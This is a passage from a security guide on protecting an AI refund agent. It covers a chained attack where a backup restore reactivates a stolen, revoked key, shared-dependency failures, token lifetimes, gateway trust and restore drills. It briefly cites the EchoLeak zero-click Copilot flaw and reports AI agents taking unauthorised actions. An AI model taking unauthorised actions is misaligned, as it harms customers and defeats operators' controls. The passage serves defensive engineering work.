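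Four of the eight controls rely on the payment component, so the company should keep it small enough for one person to review in full. The daily cap limits how much money an attacker can take, but only the limits on outbound connections and on what each job contains help protect order histories from being copied.

### A revoked key that works again

An attacker who can do little from one position may do much more by combining two. Suppose the company has built the payment component, but the component still accepts a standing key from each worker without requiring a signed job. A thief copies one of these keys at 09:00.

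The payment component refreshes its copy of the revocation list every 5 minutes, and refuses all keys if it cannot get a recent copy. Its rule is

accept(k) = F ∧ (k ∉ R)

where k is the key, F is true if the copy is recent, and R is the set of revoked keys on the list. It accepts a key only if the copy is recent and the key is not on it.

| Time | Event | Copy is recent (F) | Stolen key is on the list | Result for the stolen key |
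|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The thief copies the key | Yes | No | Accepted |
| 09:45 | The company's 09:40 revocation has taken effect | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| 11:05 | A flood has cut off the revocation service for 5 minutes | No | Yes | Refused, like every other key |
| 12:00 | Operators restore the 02:00 backup | Yes | No | Accepted |

The flood stops refunds for 55 minutes but never makes the payment component accept the stolen key. At 40 requests a second, 132,000 refund requests are left waiting. Operators wrongly conclude from the timeouts that the database is damaged, and restore last night's copy on new machines. If the attacker then ends the flood, the restore appears to have fixed the problem.

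The state at noon is the same as at 09:00, so a component that reads only F and R cannot distinguish a key that nobody has revoked from one whose revocation has disappeared.

Keeping revocations in a separate store, outside the backup, breaks the attack chain because the payment component would still find the 09:40 entry at noon. If the flood had also cut off the store, the payment component would have to keep refusing refunds until it could read the entries.

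Other changes would hinder this thief but leave the underlying weakness. Requiring a signed job would prevent the key from being used for unapproved refunds, but the restore would still bring back the permissions of revoked agents and plugins. Faster revocation would shorten the thief's first 45 minutes of access but make no difference after noon. Extra capacity would make the flood more expensive, but operators could still restore the same backup after a disk failure.

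Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, argues that reviewing components one at a time misses attacks that chain together components that each work as designed. One of Schneider's examples is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that needed no click from the victim. Schneider recommends drawing an attack tree, which puts the attacker's goal at the top and the steps that lead to it underneath. If the attacker needs every step in a group, the defender only has to block one, but if any one of them would do, the defender has to block them all.

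In this case, the attacker needs both a copy of the key and a service that accepts it. The service might accept it because a restore removed the revocation, because an insider deleted the entry, or because the service fails open. The separate store deals with the restore, but the company still has to prevent the other two.

### Controls that fail together

The company's gateway checks the revocation list when it authorises a job, the payment component checks it before paying, and the credential issuer checks it before renewing a token. If all three read the same list, they all fail when the list is wrong, so they don't provide three independent layers of protection against a revoked credential.

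Suppose each of the three checks has a 1% chance of failing during an incident. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together in one incident in a million. If the checks all rely on the same list, and that list has a 1% chance of being wrong, they fail together in at least one incident in a hundred.

Restoring the nightly backup can weaken several seemingly separate controls at once: the policy, the approval records, the revocation list and, if it is in the same database, the epoch.

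An administrator's account can have the same effect. If one person can change the gateway's policy, edit the separate store and restore backups, a thief with that person's password can defeat every control in this example. To find such shared dependencies, the company can list the data, machine, signing key and administrator that each control relies on, then look for entries that appear more than once.

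Certification may not reveal this kind of dependence. Schneider describes OWASP's May 2026 mapping between its ten main agent risks and AIUC-1, a standard auditors use to certify agents. Two of the standard's requirements, on preventing unauthorised actions and restricting unsafe tool calls, each address the core of six risks. If the refund company met both requirements through one weak gateway, it would be exposed to most of the ten risks at once. The mapping includes a warning that it "identifies relevance, not sufficiency".

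### Token lifetime against issuer outages

Short-lived tokens limit what a thief can do, but they make workers depend more heavily on the credential issuer. If N workers each renew a token when it expires, after L minutes, the issuer receives N / L requests a minute. An outage of D minutes stops

S = N × min(1, D / L)

workers by its end, provided their renewals are evenly spread.

With 600 workers and 5-minute tokens, the issuer must issue 2 tokens a second, and a 10-minute outage stops every worker. With 60-minute tokens, it issues 0.17 a second, and the same outage stops about 100 workers. Out of 6,000 worker-minutes during the outage, the company loses 4,500 with the short tokens and 500 with the long ones.

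The figure of 100 depends on the tokens' expiry times being evenly spread. If the company restarts all its workers at 09:00, their 60-minute tokens all expire at 10:00, and an outage that starts at 09:55 stops all 600. Randomly varying each token's lifetime would prevent this.

Renewing tokens early is better than choosing between 5-minute and 60-minute lifetimes. If a worker renews a 30-minute token after 15 minutes, it always has at least 15 minutes left when an outage begins.

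| Token lifetime | When workers renew | Tokens issued a second | Workers stopped by a 10-minute outage | Longest use of a stolen token if nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | At expiry | 2 | 600 | 5 minutes |
| 60 minutes | At expiry | 0.17 | About 100 | 60 minutes |
| 30 minutes | After 15 minutes | 0.67 | None | 30 minutes |

With the 30-minute tokens, about 400 workers would be overdue for renewal when the issuer recovered, so they should stagger their retries.

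The right lifetime also depends on how well the company can revoke tokens. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets a baseline lifetime and allows flexibility where an organisation can revoke tokens or detect compromised ones. IDPro, an association of identity professionals, also treats the choice of lifetime as more important where real-time revocation is missing. The refund company should not rely on revocation to justify longer token lifetimes if a restore can undo the revocation.

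Signed jobs resolve most of the conflict. A stolen token then works only for refunds the gateway has already approved, so the company can use 30-minute tokens without letting a thief create new refunds. Without signed jobs, 5-minute tokens and a second issuer would be safer.

This advantage disappears if workers need a new token for every job. At 20 refunds a second, the issuer would have to supply 20 tokens a second, and an issuer outage would stop each worker as soon as it finished its current job. The payment component can avoid this by checking the signed job directly.

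### One gateway against concentrated trust

A single gateway can consider a whole request, but an attacker who controls it can approve anything. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues for one decision-maker, a "reasoning plane" that decides whether an action may proceed. Four other planes carry out the decision through the company's existing systems for networks, identities, data and the machines where actions run.

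Tallam argues that each of these systems has only part of the information. A firewall might allow an email because it goes to an approved server, and an identity system might allow it because the agent has permission to send email. Neither would detect that the agent had just read another customer's order. The reasoning plane has the agent's plan, its earlier actions and the chain of people and agents that gave it authority, and permits only what everyone in that chain allows.

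Tallam identifies the reasoning plane as a possible target, but assumes it is trustworthy when analysing the architecture's seven main threats. Tallam also excludes denial of service, although limits on network traffic provide some protection against it. The refund company cannot exclude either threat, because a fraudster could profit from controlling its gateway or flooding it.

The architecture's evidence records might not reveal a compromised reasoning plane. Each record has to show that the reasoning plane approved the action and that the other planes carried it out consistently. If an attacker used a compromised reasoning plane to approve a refund to a new card, the record could meet both conditions.

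The company can let only the gateway grant permission, because dividing the decision among several gateways would bring back the problem of partial information. The payment component can still refuse an action. Tallam's rules allow this, because an action does not proceed if it conflicts with another plane's own constraints, which here would be the payment component's limits on cards and daily totals.

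This arrangement makes refunds less reliable. If the gateway and the payment component each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, refunds will be unavailable for about 17.5 hours a year, compared with 8.8 hours for one component. The extra protection is worth the added downtime for a component that can move money without limit.

The case for the architecture still rests mostly on reasoning. In tests of its central decision software, decisions took a few microseconds and delegated authority narrowed correctly in every trial. Tallam argues for the main security properties without formally proving them, and leaves testing the whole system with a live agent to later work.

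### Failing closed against keeping service

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance recommends that agents stop and escalate to a person when a situation is uncertain. It also recommends graceful degradation, so that some functions continue when others fail. During an outage, the company cannot keep refunds going by escalating every request to its managers. The four managers can together review 120 refunds an hour, so the 132,000 requests waiting at noon would take them 1,100 hours.

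The company should instead store most requests and escalate only urgent ones. Once the checks recover, the gateway can use its spare capacity of 10 checks a second to clear the backlog in 3 hours and 40 minutes. Staff need these figures before an attack, because a manager who knows the backlog will clear the same day has less reason to switch off the checks.

Tallam distinguishes checks that must succeed before an action takes effect from checks that can finish afterwards if the system can reverse the action. At the refund company, an agent could label a complaint as urgent before every check finishes, because staff can remove the label. A refund should wait for all of its checks because it is hard to reverse.

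### Fast recovery against fresh authority

After a failure, operators want to restore everything quickly, but doing so may also restore permissions that had been withdrawn. The company can reduce this conflict by restoring its services in two stages.

The product catalogue can return immediately, and the agent can acknowledge emails without looking up orders. Order lookups have to wait until the company has applied the missing revocations, because otherwise a revoked plugin could read customers' records. Refunds have to wait until staff have also reconciled the approvals and the queue.

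With a separate store, applying the revocations should be quick. Without one, the company would have to replace its keys and repeat many approvals. If 90 of the 900 restored jobs were above $500, the managers would need 45 minutes to review them, even if no other work arrived.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping earlier versions of an agent so that operators can return to behaviour they know is good. Restoring an earlier version should not restore permissions that have since been withdrawn, but the Centre does not discuss this.

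### An order of work

A small team should start with the controls that protect against several attackers and require little new software. For two engineers, a sensible order would be:

1. Move the payment credential out of the agent, plugins and workers and into the payment component. It should pay only the original card and stop at the daily cap.
2. Give staff a switch that stops the payment component even when the gateway is unavailable.
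3. Store revocations and used approvals outside the backup. Make the payment component refuse all refunds after a restore until a person confirms that the records are current.
4. Pin the versions of plugins and block outbound connections that the agent does not need.
5. Connect directly to one model provider instead of using a router.

Until the first three steps work, the agent should only draft refunds for staff to issue. The team can add attested routers and elaborate token systems later, because the payment component already limits the loss of money without them, though it does not protect customers' data.

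A large organisation should begin by listing every route to the payment company. Two engineers may be able to remember them all, but a company with many departments could have an old finance script or a second support system with its own payment key. Such a route would bypass all the new controls. The organisation can then follow the small team's first four steps and add the following:

- different administrators for the gateway, the payment component and the separate store;
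- signed jobs, and an epoch that lets the payment component reject old ones;
- tokens that workers renew early, with a second issuer on separate infrastructure;
- customer quotas and reserved capacity for revocations;
- attack trees that follow a request across departments.

The larger programme protects better against insiders and overload, but it adds more components that can fail, and someone has to be responsible for testing them together.

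### Tests that show whether a control works

Each test needs both a valid request and a forbidden one, because otherwise a gateway that refuses everything would pass. The company should run these tests on a copy of its system that uses the payment company's test service.

| Test | Passing result |
|---|---|
| Make a backup, revoke a key, use an approval, cut off the revocation service, then restore the backup | The old key and used approval fail; a current key works after staff confirm the records |
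| Stop the credential issuer for 10 minutes | No worker stops, and renewals do not all arrive at once when it recovers |
| Change the card number in a stored job | The payment component rejects the job but pays an unaltered one |
| Use the gateway's test signing key to approve a refund to a new card | The payment component still refuses |
| Try to reach the payment company from the agent's and a worker's machines | Both connections fail |
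| Send 100 requests a second to the gateway for ten minutes | No unchecked refund goes out, and staff can still revoke a key |
| Use the stop switch while 50 refunds are in progress | The payment component sends nothing new, and staff can account for every refund it had already sent |
| Publish a new version of a test plugin | The agent keeps using the approved version |

The restore drill repeats the combined attack and is the most important test for this company. Operators should run it from their normal written procedure, because the engineer who built the separate store might remember a step that the instructions omit. They should record how long each stage takes. If recovery takes six hours and the company can tolerate only two, staff may skip the checks in a real emergency.

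Schneider suggests asking what would happen if an attacker bypassed a control, someone misconfigured it, or an attacker knew about it and adapted. The company can use these questions to vary its tests. For example, an attacker who knows about the daily cap might use it up each morning with false refunds on genuine orders, leaving nothing for honest customers. The cap would work as intended, but the company would also need a limit for each customer.

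The results apply only to the configuration the company tested. *Agentic Security*, a presentation on OWASP's work (Sotiropoulos, 2026), warns against treating assurance as "one and done". The refund company should repeat the relevant tests after changing its gateway, backup software or payment provider, and run the full restore drill at least once a year.

### Guidance from the UK's NCSC and from NIST

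The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped write the guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre published on 1 May 2026. One scenario in the guidance resembles the refund company's situation. An attacker compromises a scheduling component used by a customer-support agent, which continues to rely on permissions it checked earlier. The attacker then reaches other agents that handle billing and refunds.

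The guidance recommends checking identity and permission centrally for every request and replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when a job is done. It also advises against relying on a single security mechanism. A gateway with an independent payment component would satisfy both recommendations, though the guidance does not describe one.

The guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, a stricter limit than the refund company sets. Automatic refunds of up to $500 may not qualify. Starting with an agent that only drafts refunds would follow the advice more closely and give the company time to test its controls.

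The NCSC published further advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the advice calls for strong sandboxes in higher-risk deployments, short-lived credentials where possible, and the ability to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model. The refund company's switch has to stop the payment component too, because queued refunds would otherwise continue. The NCSC describes this advice as interim and is preparing formal guidance to replace it.

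NIST's work on agents is less complete. In its 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST asks organisations how they identify agents and which standards they need. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST plans to adapt existing identity standards and wants records that trace an agent's action to the person who delegated the authority. The `sub` and `act` fields in the refund company's tokens would support such records.

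A separate NIST project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, will adapt the agency's main catalogue of security controls to AI. It took its present name in October 2026, after an executive order required US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents. NIST plans separate sets of controls for single agents and for groups of agents. The project's October update included a detailed outline only for predictive AI, meaning systems that make forecasts or classifications.

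The draft by Galluzzo and Regenscheid is more useful to the refund company for now, even though they wrote it for federal agencies and cloud providers. It covers the lifetimes of both signing keys and tokens, and recommends limiting which services trust each key. For example, the payment component should trust the gateway's key to approve refunds, but not to change the daily cap.
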